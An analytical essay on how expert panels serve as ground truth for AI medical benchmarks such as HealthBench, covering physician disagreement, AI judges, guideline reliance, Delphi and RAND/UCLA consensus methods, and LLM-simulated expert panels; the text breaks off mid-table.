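Removing the harshest and most lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement, because differences in leniency explain only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying doctors, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explains another 15.8% of the variance, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the content of the conversations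 did little to predict where doctors would disagree.

Disagreement between doctors accounts for only part of the 81.8%, although Borgohain and Mariathas largely interpret the figure that way. Their calculation has no term for the answer that the doctors were grading. If one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and another does not, every doctor may agree about both, yet the difference between the verdicts still counts as unexplained. The split rate allows a rough correction, because for yes-or-no verdicts the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of doctors disagree. That gives 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of the variance, and differences between answers that the doctors agreed about make up a little over 20%.

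Some of the disagreement between physicians may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw a borderline sample a second time repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Physicians had separately sorted some of the conversations into three groups according to their uncertainty. One group had reducible uncertainty, which more information would remove, as when a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning a kidney disease. Another had irreducible uncertainty, which remains however much the user says, because medicine has no settled answer.

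| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases on which doctors split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. A likely explanation is that the doctors only had to judge how an answer handled the uncertainty, not resolve it themselves. Two doctors who would give opposite advice about a treatment can still agree that an answer was right to call the evidence weak. Among the groups of criteria, those about hedging produced the fewest splits (19.2%) and those about asking for missing context the most (30.0%), which fits this explanation.

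If so, a panel may be a better guide to when a model should admit uncertainty than to what it should conclude. OpenAI could also add the missing details to its test conversations, but this would probably not reduce disagreement much, because the type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagree.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Arora and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 judges correctly, because the only standard in the comparison is the doctors' opinion. They examine the 5,105 cases in which two doctors and GPT-4.1 each decided whether an answer was factually accurate.

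| The two doctors' verdicts | GPT-4.1 said accurate | GPT-4.1 said inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both said accurate | 3,175 | 221 |
| Split | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both said inaccurate | 246 | 205 |

All three agreed in 3,380 cases (3,175 + 205), or 66.2% of the total. Kaul and Khurshid suppose these unanimous verdicts are correct and consider two possibilities for the other 1,725.

In the first scenario, GPT-4.1 is wrong every time at least one doctor disagreed with it, which makes it 66.2% accurate. Both doctors are right in the 467 cases where they both disagreed with it, and one is right in each of the 1,258 cases where they split, so their individual verdicts are about 88% accurate. In the second scenario, GPT-4.1 is always right. Every verdict that disagreed with it is therefore wrong, and the doctors' accuracy falls to about 79%. The labels are the same in both scenarios, so they cannot be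 used to tell whether GPT-4.1 is much worse or much better than the doctors.

Neither extreme is likely. If GPT-4.1 is right in half the cases where the two doctors disagree, and wrong whenever both doctors contradict it, its accuracy as a judge is about 79%. Its accuracy could even be below 66%, because two doctors and a model trained on medical texts can make the same mistake.

The table also shows that GPT-4.1 passed the answer in 246 (55%) of the 451 cases where both doctors found it inaccurate. This weakness isn't visible in the overall agreement rate. GPT-4.1 agreed with an individual doctor 79% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other (75%). Its agreement rate is that high mainly because most answers were acceptable and it passed most answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is low in both comparisons, at about 0.26 between the doctors and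 0.24 between a doctor and GPT-4.1.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a weak grader can look like an expert when the correct answer is defined as whatever most experts say. If 90% of experts give that answer, another expert will match it about 90% of the time, while a coin flip will match it 50% of the time. If only 60% give it, another expert will match it about 60% of the time and is hard to tell from the coin flip.

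They found this pattern in a set of 500 chest X-rays, with correct answers supplied by five radiologists. One task was to spot medical devices in the image. When all five agreed, three other radiologists were right 98% of the time on average and Google's Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time. When the five split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report results separately for each level of expert agreement.

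HealthBench allows only a crude version of this because most of its cases have just two graders. In the 3,847 accuracy cases where the doctors agreed with each other, GPT-4.1 matched them 88% of the time, the same rate as a judge that passed every answer would have had.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer AI judges match physicians' verdicts more closely. For JHealthBench-L, physicians discussed their disagreements and settled on a final set of verdicts. On a scale that gives equal weight to passes and fails, the best AI judge scored 0.85 against that set, whereas the physicians had scored 0.76 against one another before the discussion. However, a judge that matches physicians more closely also repeats their mistakes.

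### Following guidelines on paper and in practice

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in 2026, with 525 conversations that medical professionals started and 1,135 criteria from clinicians. Kaul and Khurshid used it to test whether doctors who write criteria draw on their own experience or on official documents. They used an AI model to help search for a passage in a clinical guideline or similar document that supported each criterion.

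They set aside 150 criteria about matters such as formatting. Of the other 985, 881 (89%) had support in a document, and only 28 contradicted one. They lowered the 89% to 86% to allow for errors. Large studies they cite found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time.

Kaul and Khurshid suggest that doctors may defer to documents when they face an abstract grading task and use more of their own judgement with patients. They cite a study which found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, whose care they have every reason to choose carefully. But the two percentages measure different things, because a doctor who forgets a recommended test, or has no time for it, departs from the guideline without disagreeing with it. A rubric based on ordinary practice would include those lapses.

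The 86% weakens the case for a large panel, because doctors who consult the same guideline are not judging independently. Their agreement may largely reflect the judgement of the committee that wrote it. Such committees can be wrong, as with the old advice to keep peanuts away from infants.

Guidelines can also suit an individual patient badly. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart disease who often missed her medication. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was making her legs swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. ChatGPT for Clinicians advised stopping the diltiazem because it can worsen heart failure, but did not recognise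 that it was causing the swelling. One published success cannot show how often guidelines suit patients badly, and Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that their examples involve a fair amount of scientific uncertainty.

### Grading by evidence or by outcomes

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, want developers to rely less on individual doctors' opinions. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline, so that developers could find every criterion that depended on a guideline if it changed. They would also give more weight to criteria backed by stronger evidence, as rated by GRADE, a common system for assessing the certainty of medical evidence. Local circumstances could override the general rule.

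This plan has not yet been tested. Because most of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional already match a guideline, it would mainly help there by making the evidence visible and easier to update. It would help more with criteria that reflect one doctor's habits. But evidence ratings are a poor measure of importance. Nobody will run a trial in which half the people with crushing chest pain are told not to call an ambulance, so some of the most important advice lacks the kind of evidence that earns the highest rating. Guidelines also come from expert committees, so relying on them moves part of the problem from one panel to another.

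Kaul and Khurshid would go further and use patient outcomes. They argue that doctors have limited chances to learn which treatments work, because they never see how the same patient would have fared on a different one. Randomised trials address this problem by comparing similar groups of patients given different treatments. An evaluator could ask a model to predict the results of completed trials and score its predictions. Kaul and Khurshid would also train models on long-term patient records, so that AI could eventually help write guidelines instead of only citing them.

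Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 studies of language models that dealt at least nominally with treatment, and 702 (89%) took guidelines or human opinion as the ground truth. Only 16 offered a reusable test of treatment decisions based on real outcomes, and none of those used randomised trials.

Outcome data have their own weaknesses, many of which Kaul and Khurshid discuss. Medical records are private and fragmented. Trials often exclude the kinds of patients doctors see every day, and they measure average effects, while a user wants to know about one person. Outcomes also cannot settle questions of values. A trial might show that a drug adds three months of life and causes constant nausea, but the patient still has to decide whether that is worth it.

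### Scoring against the spread of opinion

Another option is to keep the disagreement in the ground truth. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell how urgently someone needs care. The four possible answers are to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within a day or two, or go to an emergency department now. Some of the cases come from HealthBench. Twenty emergency physicians took part, with five independently rating each of 667 cases. They agreed well on 450 and were badly divided on the other 217.

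For the divided cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of the doctors' ratings with the spread of each model's answers when they asked it the same question five times. None of the 12 models matched the doctors' spread closely. The models' answers generally varied less than the doctors' ratings, so a user would see more confidence than doctors have as a group.

It is less clear that a good model should match the spread of physicians' opinions. Suppose three doctors in five would send a patient with certain symptoms to the emergency department. If a model told 60% of users with those symptoms to go and the rest to wait, it would match the panel's split, but each user would hear only one recommendation, chosen at random. It would be more helpful to tell every user that doctors disagree and why the cautious choice might be sensible, even though this would not reproduce the split.

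Five doctors also give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides among all doctors. If 30% of all doctors would choose the emergency department, a panel of five will include none of them about 17% of the time. The 20 physicians in AcuityBench all worked in emergency medicine at Columbia University, and family doctors might divide differently. Elangovan and colleagues add that even when answers are scored against a distribution, an expert is still hard to distinguish from a random guesser on questions that divide the field.

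In a follow-up test, another expert physician reviewed 20 of the most divided cases and agreed with the panel's median in only six, which suggests that the median means little in such cases. The reviewer agreed in ten cases with GPT-5.4, which had seen all the panel's ratings before it chose. HealthBench reduces such a case to a criterion that an answer either meets or does not.

### When the doctors come from another country

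HealthBench's doctors came from 60 countries, but a rubric written for one country may not suit another. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), the first Japanese study of HealthBench, used an AI model to sort all 5,000 conversations and their rubrics by how well they fitted Japan. The model classed 82% of the conversations as suitable without changes, but only 39% of the rubrics. Good answers vary more between countries than the questions people ask.

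For example, a user with newly diagnosed diabetes asked what to eat. GPT-4.1's Japanese answer recommended protein from lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). It failed a criterion partly because it did not mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The 39% is uncertain because no Japanese doctor checked the sorting, and because a single criterion can make a rubric of a dozen fail to fit.

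JHealthBench-L provides better evidence, though on a smaller scale. It adapted 79 conversations. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, specialist physicians accepted or revised them, and two other physicians checked each case. To compare the finished version with a plain machine translation, the paper graded answers from 18 models under both.

The effect is clearest in the chest-pain conversation, where the user wrote in Japanese. The translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance on a Brazilian number, and none of the 54 answers earned them. When the criterion instead named 119, Japan's emergency number, 48 answers did. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the Japanese one. The phone number was not the only reason for the difference, because the translated rubric also penalised answers that did not tell the user to take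 aspirin.

Little of this shows in the overall results. The average score rose by less than three points, and the models finished in nearly the same order. But where the conversation was the same in both versions, changing a criterion reversed the verdict on the same answer 17.7% of the time. Regrading with an unchanged criterion reversed it 7.3% of the time, so the change itself accounts for about ten percentage points. Translated rubrics may therefore be adequate for ranking models but not for training them, since training would teach a model whatever each individual criterion rewards.

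The experiment probably understates how much a new panel could change, because the Japanese physicians began with the original conversations, criteria and points. They accepted GPT-5.5's proposal for 81% of the criteria and wrote only 4% from scratch. Physicians who started without these materials might have cared about different things. Better local knowledge also didn't remove disagreement. When two of the Japanese physicians independently graded the same answers, they agreed 76% of the time (kappa 0.51).

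### Who should judge tone, caution and referral

Defenders of HealthBench can reply that much of it was never meant to measure factual truth. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria, and by majority vote about 70% were normative, meaning they expressed a view on what a good answer ought to do. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain. No trial can determine how gently a chatbot should raise the possibility of cancer. Kaul and Khurshid themselves accept that people are the ultimate arbiters of empathy, social norms and ethics. Physicians have more practice than most people at giving bad news and deciding who needs to be seen.

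Physicians also know when a pleasant tone is dangerous. Linzmayer and colleagues found that models conveyed less urgency in conversation than when they had to choose one of the four levels. Claude Opus 4.7 underestimated the urgency of 7% of the clear cases when it had to choose, but 26% in conversation. A common fault in emergencies was to start by suggesting a call to the doctor and mention the emergency department only later. A layperson might find such an answer calm and considerate, but an emergency physician would know that some readers stop after the first paragraph.

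Still, the people who judge these qualities don't have to be doctors. A developer could ask doctors whether an answer was safe and ask patients whether it felt cold or condescending, which patients can judge better.

Questions about caution and referral involve both medical facts and value judgments. A doctor can estimate the chance that a headache is a sign of something serious, but whether to send the person to hospital also depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to make an unnecessary trip. If missing one is 50 times as bad, referral makes sense whenever the risk is above about 2% (1/51). If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is nearly 5% (1/21). Two doctors who agree that the risk is 3% can therefore give opposite advice without either making a medical mistake.

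Doctors disagreed on 25.8% of the HealthBench judgements about emergency referrals, more than the average for all criteria. Some of that disagreement may come from different estimates of the risk, and some from different views about how much risk is acceptable. An unnecessary trip can take an hour from one patient and cost another a month's wages, and it also takes a place in a crowded emergency department. Doctors have no special authority over how to weigh those burdens. OpenAI could ask physicians to estimate the risk and ask patients and the wider public how much risk justifies a referral, but a doctor who marks a criterion as met or not met answers both questions at once.

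## The Delphi method: does polling experts in rounds improve accuracy?

The physicians who adapted HealthBench for Japan settled disagreements through discussion. Discussion lets experts correct one another's mistakes, but it also lets a confident or senior member sway the others. The Delphi method is meant to let experts correct one another without that influence. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer devised it in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation that worked for the Air Force. Researchers now use it to forecast technology, estimate risks and write medical guidance.

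### How the method works

A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately. The facilitator then tells them how the group answered, usually as the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (which mark off the middle half of the answers). Sometimes the experts also see anonymous reasons from people whose answers were unusually high or low. Everyone answers again, and after two or more rounds the facilitator takes the median of the final answers as the group's answer.

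In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains which fault of committees each feature of the method should correct. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant members, since the people who talk the most don't reliably know the most. Controlled feedback reduces what Dalkey calls noise, meaning talk that serves the interests of the group or its members but doesn't help solve the problem. The statistical summary reduces the pressure to conform, because every member's final answer counts and nobody has to sign a common statement. The method can therefore produce a group answer even when members still disagree widely. The RAND/UCLA method, a medical descendant, adds a meeting and a nine-point scale.

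### Dalkey's experiments

Dalkey and his colleagues tested the method in 1968 on questions whose answers they could look up but the participants could only estimate. They paid groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 and the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

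After the students saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again, the new median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, farther away on 51 and unchanged on 80. When the median moved, it improved 64% of the time. In each of the 11 groups, it improved at least as often as it got worse. Dalkey still thought the size of the improvement unimpressive. Answering a second time did not by itself explain the improvement, because in a group that answered again a day later without feedback, nine medians improved and nine got worse.

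The comparison with face-to-face groups was smaller, with ten graduate students in two groups of five. Each group answered half of 20 questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire was closer to the truth on 13 questions and discussion on seven. If the two methods were equally good, the questionnaire would do at least this well about 13% of the time. In a second experiment, 23 people had a round of anonymous feedback, which improved eight medians and worsened four. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, which improved nine and worsened eight. These two experiments mainly suggest that discussion did not help much, though Dalkey concluded that it tends to make group estimates worse.

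Dalkey also found that the students who kept their first answer had usually been closer to the truth than those who changed it. So when the others moved towards the middle of the group, they tended to pull the average in the right direction. This explanation depends on the less knowledgeable members being the ones who change their answers. In a panel of professionals, it might instead be the busiest or the least stubborn who do.

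The students' answers also converged much more than they improved. In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers tended to have larger errors, so the spread was a useful guide to accuracy. After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error than before. Dalkey wrote that there was good reason to think "too much convergence has occurred". Agreement that experts reach separately is therefore better evidence than the same agreement after they have seen the group's answer.

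### How a panel can agree on a worse answer

Suppose seven doctors estimate what percentage of patients with a certain symptom will need surgery, and the true figure is 40%. After the first round, the facilitator sends them the median, 42%, and a persuasive argument from the doctor who said 70%. That doctor works at a specialist hospital that sees the most serious cases, but the others don't know this because the answers are anonymous.

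| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 20% | 35% |
| Doctor B | 30% | 40% |
| Doctor C | 38% | 47% |
| Doctor D | 42% | 42% |
| Doctor E | 50% | 50% |
| Doctor F | 60% | 52% |
| Doctor G | 70% | 55% |
| Median | 42% | 47% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 50 points | 20 points |
| Error of the median | 2 points | 7 points |

The doctors now agree much more closely, but the panel's answer is worse because Doctor C crossed the median in the wrong direction. As Dalkey points out, the median stays where it was if the group simply moves towards it, and shifts only if somebody crosses it.

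The doctors would have little reason to suspect a problem. The average error of their individual estimates has fallen from about 13 points to about seven. If the facilitator had defined consensus as at least 75% of the panel being within ten points of the median, the panel would have missed that threshold in the first round, when three of the seven doctors were within ten points, and met it in the second, when six were.

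### What later experiments found

Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the results of later experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

The count of 12 studies in favor of Delphi and two against makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rowe and Wright list those studies in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Only five of the 12 reported a statistically significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been chance. The remaining two found an advantage only under some conditions. In one of the two studies against Delphi, the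 groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round average on seven of eight items.

In another study, not counted in the score against discussion groups, Delphi did better than discussion on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. The forecasting result is a concern because people mostly use Delphi when they cannot look up the answer, although the forecasts may simply have been harder. A more recent experiment, *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), gave ten factual questions to 227 people and found no significant overall difference between Delphi and ordinary meetings. Delphi was more accurate on two questions and equally accurate on eight. The participants had no special information to share, so this was a poor test of whether Delphi helps a panel combine different kinds of knowledge.

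Most of the experiments used students, which is a weakness because students had little reason to defend a guess about the diameter of Jupiter and could sensibly move towards the average. Experts have reasons for their estimates and may ignore an average given without any. In one study that Rowe and Wright describe, computing staff and naval personnel answered questions about their own fields and about other subjects. Over the rounds, their accuracy rose on questions in their own fields and fell on the others.

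The laboratory versions also left out much of the procedure. Real panels often begin by deciding which questions matter, whereas the experimenters supplied the questions. Many experiments showed participants only the average answers as feedback. When Rowe and Wright compared types of feedback, accuracy improved most when people saw reasons without averages. People who saw reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Dalkey had found no benefit from reasons, but his students probably had few good reasons for their answers about telephones in Africa. A well-run panel of real experts might therefore do better than the experiments suggest, but it might also do worse, because experts' careers and funding can depend on the answer.

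### Sackman's critique

The best-known criticism of Delphi also came from RAND. In *Delphi Critique*, Sackman (1975) examined about 150 studies and recommended that governments and companies stop using the conventional method until experiments had established its principles.

Sackman's central objection was that the experts' agreement might be conformity. He compared Delphi with an experiment by Muzafer Sherif in which people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed but seemed to drift. People who judged alone reported very different distances, but people who heard one another's estimates soon settled on a shared figure. Sackman thought the median had the same effect on a Delphi panel. The experts know that the facilitator will publish the median as the best estimate, and those who keep a different answer may have to justify themselves and cause another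 tedious round.

He also described a 1930s study in which people predicted the following year's membership of the US Communist Party. When they had no figures to go on, the middle half of their predictions ranged from 100,000 to a million. The researcher then gave the same people past membership figures that were five times too high, and that range narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. People who had received the correct figures mostly predicted between 30,000 and 40,000. This shows how easily a number can lead people to agree on a wrong answer. But the participants had more reason to trust apparently official records than panellists have to trust their colleagues' average opinion.

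Sackman's other main argument was that experts often did no better than laypeople. In a study for Bell Canada, 25 housewives and 26 experts made very similar forecasts about communication services in the home. In a 1950 study, the better-informed half of a group got 56% of its short-term predictions right and the other half got 50%. In an informal exercise, Sackman's students put future developments in automation in much the same order as a RAND panel had.

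Some of this evidence is weaker than Sackman allowed. Several of the studies were small, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. In one comparison of economic forecasts, the more experienced group was more accurate on 20 items and the less experienced group on 10, which Sackman counted as a marginal result at best. Other studies measured expertise by asking people how confident they were. Rowe and Wright cite an experiment in which choosing people by an outside measure of expertise improved accuracy, while choosing them by confidence did not. But they partly agree with Sackman about forecasting, reporting that expertise is of limited value for predicting change and more useful for judging present conditions.

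Sackman also thought anonymity made everyone less responsible. The panellists can't be blamed for their answers, the facilitator only reports what they said, and the client can claim to have followed expert advice. He timed himself answering one questionnaire as a panellist and averaged 19 seconds per question. Forum AI's case for well-known experts rests on the principle that people judge more carefully when their reputations are at stake. A facilitator could get some of the benefits of both anonymity and accountability by keeping the answers anonymous during the rounds and publishing them with names afterwards, although panellists who expected this might be less willing to change their minds.

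Polling in rounds also does not correct for a badly chosen panel. Sackman observed that facilitators tend to recruit people they know, who often think alike and want their field to look important. If all the panelists expect a technology to arrive sooner than it will, feedback will only reassure them.

Helmer dismissed the critique as resting almost entirely on misconception. Dalkey's data provide the strongest reply to the charge of conformity. Among students whose answers were equally far from the median, those who were farther from the truth changed their answers more, so the students must have been using some knowledge of their own as well as following the group. Sherif's participants had no such knowledge. Even so, Dalkey found that the median influenced the students' changes much more than the truth did. He could separate the two influences only because he knew the correct answers,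 so nobody can make the same check on a contested question.

### Choosing a threshold for consensus

Most Delphi studies in health now aim for consensus, although Dalkey's procedure does not require the experts to agree. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 of these studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of the panel agreeing. Common cut-offs are 70%, 75% and 80%.

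These consensus thresholds are largely conventions. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* adopted 75% because it was the median threshold in a review of 100 earlier Delphi studies. *Lung Ultrasound-Guided Non-Fiberobronchoscopic Bronchoalveolar Lavage for Neonatal Atelectatic Pulmonary Disease Treatment* notes that 70% is generally considered enough but uses 85% to increase the "authority" of its recommendations. Meeting a higher threshold shows broader support within the panel, but not that the panel is right or represents its field. If 60% of all specialists agree with a statement, a randomly chosen panel of 13 would still reach the ten votes needed to pass a 75% threshold about 17% of the time.

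In many recent studies, researchers report that they fixed the threshold for consensus in advance, which stops them from lowering it after seeing the votes. Readers can check this most easily when the researchers have published their plan. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review*, a Delphi study of journal editors, registered its protocol in August 2025. *A study protocol for international consensus guidelines on music therapy* sets a threshold of 80% before the panel votes. But *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a review of at least 70 articles in ear, nose and throat medicine, found an explicit study protocol in only 19 and a proper definition of "expert" in only 17.

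Even with a fixed percentage, researchers have a good deal of freedom in how they treat statements that fall short. In the music therapy study, the panel will reconsider statements that narrowly fail, for up to five rounds. The lung study rewrote failed statements and resubmitted them. Rewriting can remove an ambiguity, but it can also produce a statement so vague that nobody objects to it. *Prioritising measures and interventions to strengthen research reproducibility* set its threshold at 70% and had a final panel reconsider items that fell just short.

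Participants also drop out between rounds. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* began with 16 participants and a 70% threshold, which required 12 votes. Only 11 took part in the second round, so eight votes, half the original panel, were enough for consensus. If dissenters leave, the percentage in agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind.

The answer scale also affects how much consensus a panel reaches. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment that applied the same 75% cut-off to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the number of points that counted as agreement varied. They also cite evidence that panellists were more likely to move towards the group when they learned that agreement was already above 75%, so announcing a consensus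 can increase agreement.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by treating disagreement as a result. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used a consensus threshold of 85% and reported the statements that failed as areas of divergence. If a study publishes only the statements that passed, a developer who wants a model to report such divisions can't learn from the study what they were.

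### Replacing the panel with language models

Because a Delphi study can take months, researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 "virtual experts" in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst, all copies of GPT-4o-mini. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), one model plays every panellist and the facilitator, with different instructions for each role.

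In the most careful test so far, *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked panels of five simulated experts to predict how well an AI system would do on cybersecurity tests, given the results of other systems. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by about five or six percentage points on average, whereas averaging the other systems' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. This is good evidence that the models can make such estimates, but not evidence for the Delphi method, because the simulated experts answered these questions only once and received no feedback.

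Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels estimated the chance that someone with an AI model's help could develop malicious software. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1's panel came within five points of one of them. In another, experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2050 under strong warming. Both models' median estimates were about half the human panel's, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

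Giving a model different roles added little diversity. On questions about ransomware, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. When different models played the same role, they differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after feedback. In the malicious software study, replacing the five specialist roles with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by three points or less. Fifty copies of one model are therefore close to Goldman's guru with 49 followers, and polling them all adds almost nothing to asking one. Lorenz and Fritz warn that the final spread understates the uncertainty, and they recommend looking at first-round answers and at disagreement between models.

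A simulated panel has some uses. Researchers can run it again with one piece of evidence removed to see how much the answer depended on it, which would be impractical with busy professionals. It can also expose a badly written question. Lorenz and Fritz found that their panels had given low estimates of ransom payments because the instructions could be read in two ways, and rewording the instructions largely removed the gap. A model may even estimate some quantities better than human experts, but the evidence for that would be its record on questions with known answers, not the number of simulated experts or their agreement. Finding out what specialists now think, or how divided they are, still requires asking them.

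The limits are clearest on questions of value. Dalkey's experiments dealt only with facts, and he noted some evidence that people who express personal values hardly converge after feedback. He suggested that convergence might be one sign that a value question has a correct answer. This is a weak test by Sackman's argument, because people can also converge on questions that have no correct answer.

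*PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, December 2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek score how strongly education rules should protect six things, including students, the truthfulness of what schools teach, personal data and the institutions themselves. After one round of feedback, the three models gave identical scores on four of the six. One model did not change any of its scores, and in the published table every change by the other two moved their scores closer to that model's.

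The models' initial scores may have differed more than the published scores suggest. In one model's explanation, its score for institutions fell from 7, but the table shows it rising from 5 to 5.5. All five of that model's explanations for its changes give a different starting score from the table. If the explanations are right, the model originally ranked institutions above data, and a single round of feedback reversed that order.

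Khan and Prithula present the final ranking as a challenge to regulators who put data protection first. They acknowledge that nobody can currently verify the scores, that language models lack experience of classrooms, and that the models' judgements carry less legitimacy than people's. They recommend that human experts check the results, especially before anyone uses them to make policy. Those experts could correct a model's mistakes about how schools work, but parents, pupils and teachers would still have no say in what the rules should protect.

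## The RAND/UCLA panels: would a second panel agree?

Even when a panel's members agree, a different group of equally good experts might have reached another answer. Forum AI's researchers leave open whether a second panel would have labeled NewsBench differently. In medicine, researchers have convened second and third panels to see whether they would agree with the first. They used the appropriateness method, which RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed in the 1980s by adding a meeting to the Delphi procedure.

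The method began with the question of why doctors in some places operated far more often than doctors elsewhere. One suspicion was that the busier places were performing unnecessary operations. Shekelle (2008), in *Appropriateness criteria*, recalls that the investigators first hoped to identify these from published research, but gave up after examining the literature on six procedures. Randomised trials are slow and expensive, and researchers often run them under ideal conditions, as Brook, Chassin and colleagues (1991) point out in *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies*. For most kinds of patients, somebody had to use clinical judgement to fill the gaps in the evidence.

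### From patient scenarios to verdicts

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps. The organisers review the research and write a list of patient scenarios, each detailed enough that one answer should fit every patient it describes. A typical scenario specifies how severe a patient's chest pain is, which arteries are diseased, how well the heart pumps, what a stress test showed and how risky surgery would be. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000.

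The panellists, usually nine, read the review and rate every scenario at home on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means the procedure's expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean that the two are about equal or that the panellist cannot tell. Practised panellists rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour, or about one every 20 seconds, which is roughly Sackman's pace when he timed himself on a Delphi questionnaire.

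The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member sees how the whole group rated each scenario, and a moderator concentrates on those where the ratings are far apart. Sometimes the panellists disagree about the medicine, and sometimes they have simply pictured different patients. The moderator does not push them towards consensus. After the discussion, everyone rates every scenario again, and these second ratings produce the verdict:

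| Second-round ratings from a panel of nine | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Median of 7 to 9 | Appropriate |
| Median of 4 to 6 | Uncertain |
| Median of 1 to 3 | Inappropriate |
| At least three ratings of 1–3 and at least three of 7–9, whatever the median | Uncertain |

In some studies, the panel also judges which of the appropriate procedures are necessary, meaning it would be improper not to offer them. Researchers can then compare the panel's ratings with medical records to identify overuse, where patients had inappropriate procedures, and underuse, where patients didn't get necessary ones.

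"Uncertain" can therefore mean that the experts think the benefits and harms balance, that they do not know, or that they are split.

The verdicts also include a value judgement. The manual defines a procedure as appropriate if its benefits exceed its harms by enough to make it "worth doing", leaving cost aside. For a heart operation, this means weighing pain relief against a risk of death, and patients differ about that. Hearing about patients' preferences may not change the experts' ratings much. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness* describes panels on spinal manipulation and mobilisation for back and neck pain whose ratings changed very little after presentations on preferences and costs. Meeting in person had a larger effect on how closely the panellists agreed. In one set of 450 back-pain scenarios, they agreed on 79 when rating at home and 177 when rating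 at the meeting, while the average median moved only from 5.2 to 5.0. None of the increase in agreement was due to the presentations. As in Dalkey's experiments, agreement within a panel partly reflects the procedure, so it is a poor guide to what another panel would decide.

### Three panels for the same question

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the method three times each for coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or by angioplasty, which widens the artery from inside) and hysterectomy (removal of the womb). Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew three nine-member panels for each procedure by stratified random sampling, selecting at random within each group of doctors so that the panels would have a similar mix. The three panels rated the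 same scenarios independently.

| Verdict | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
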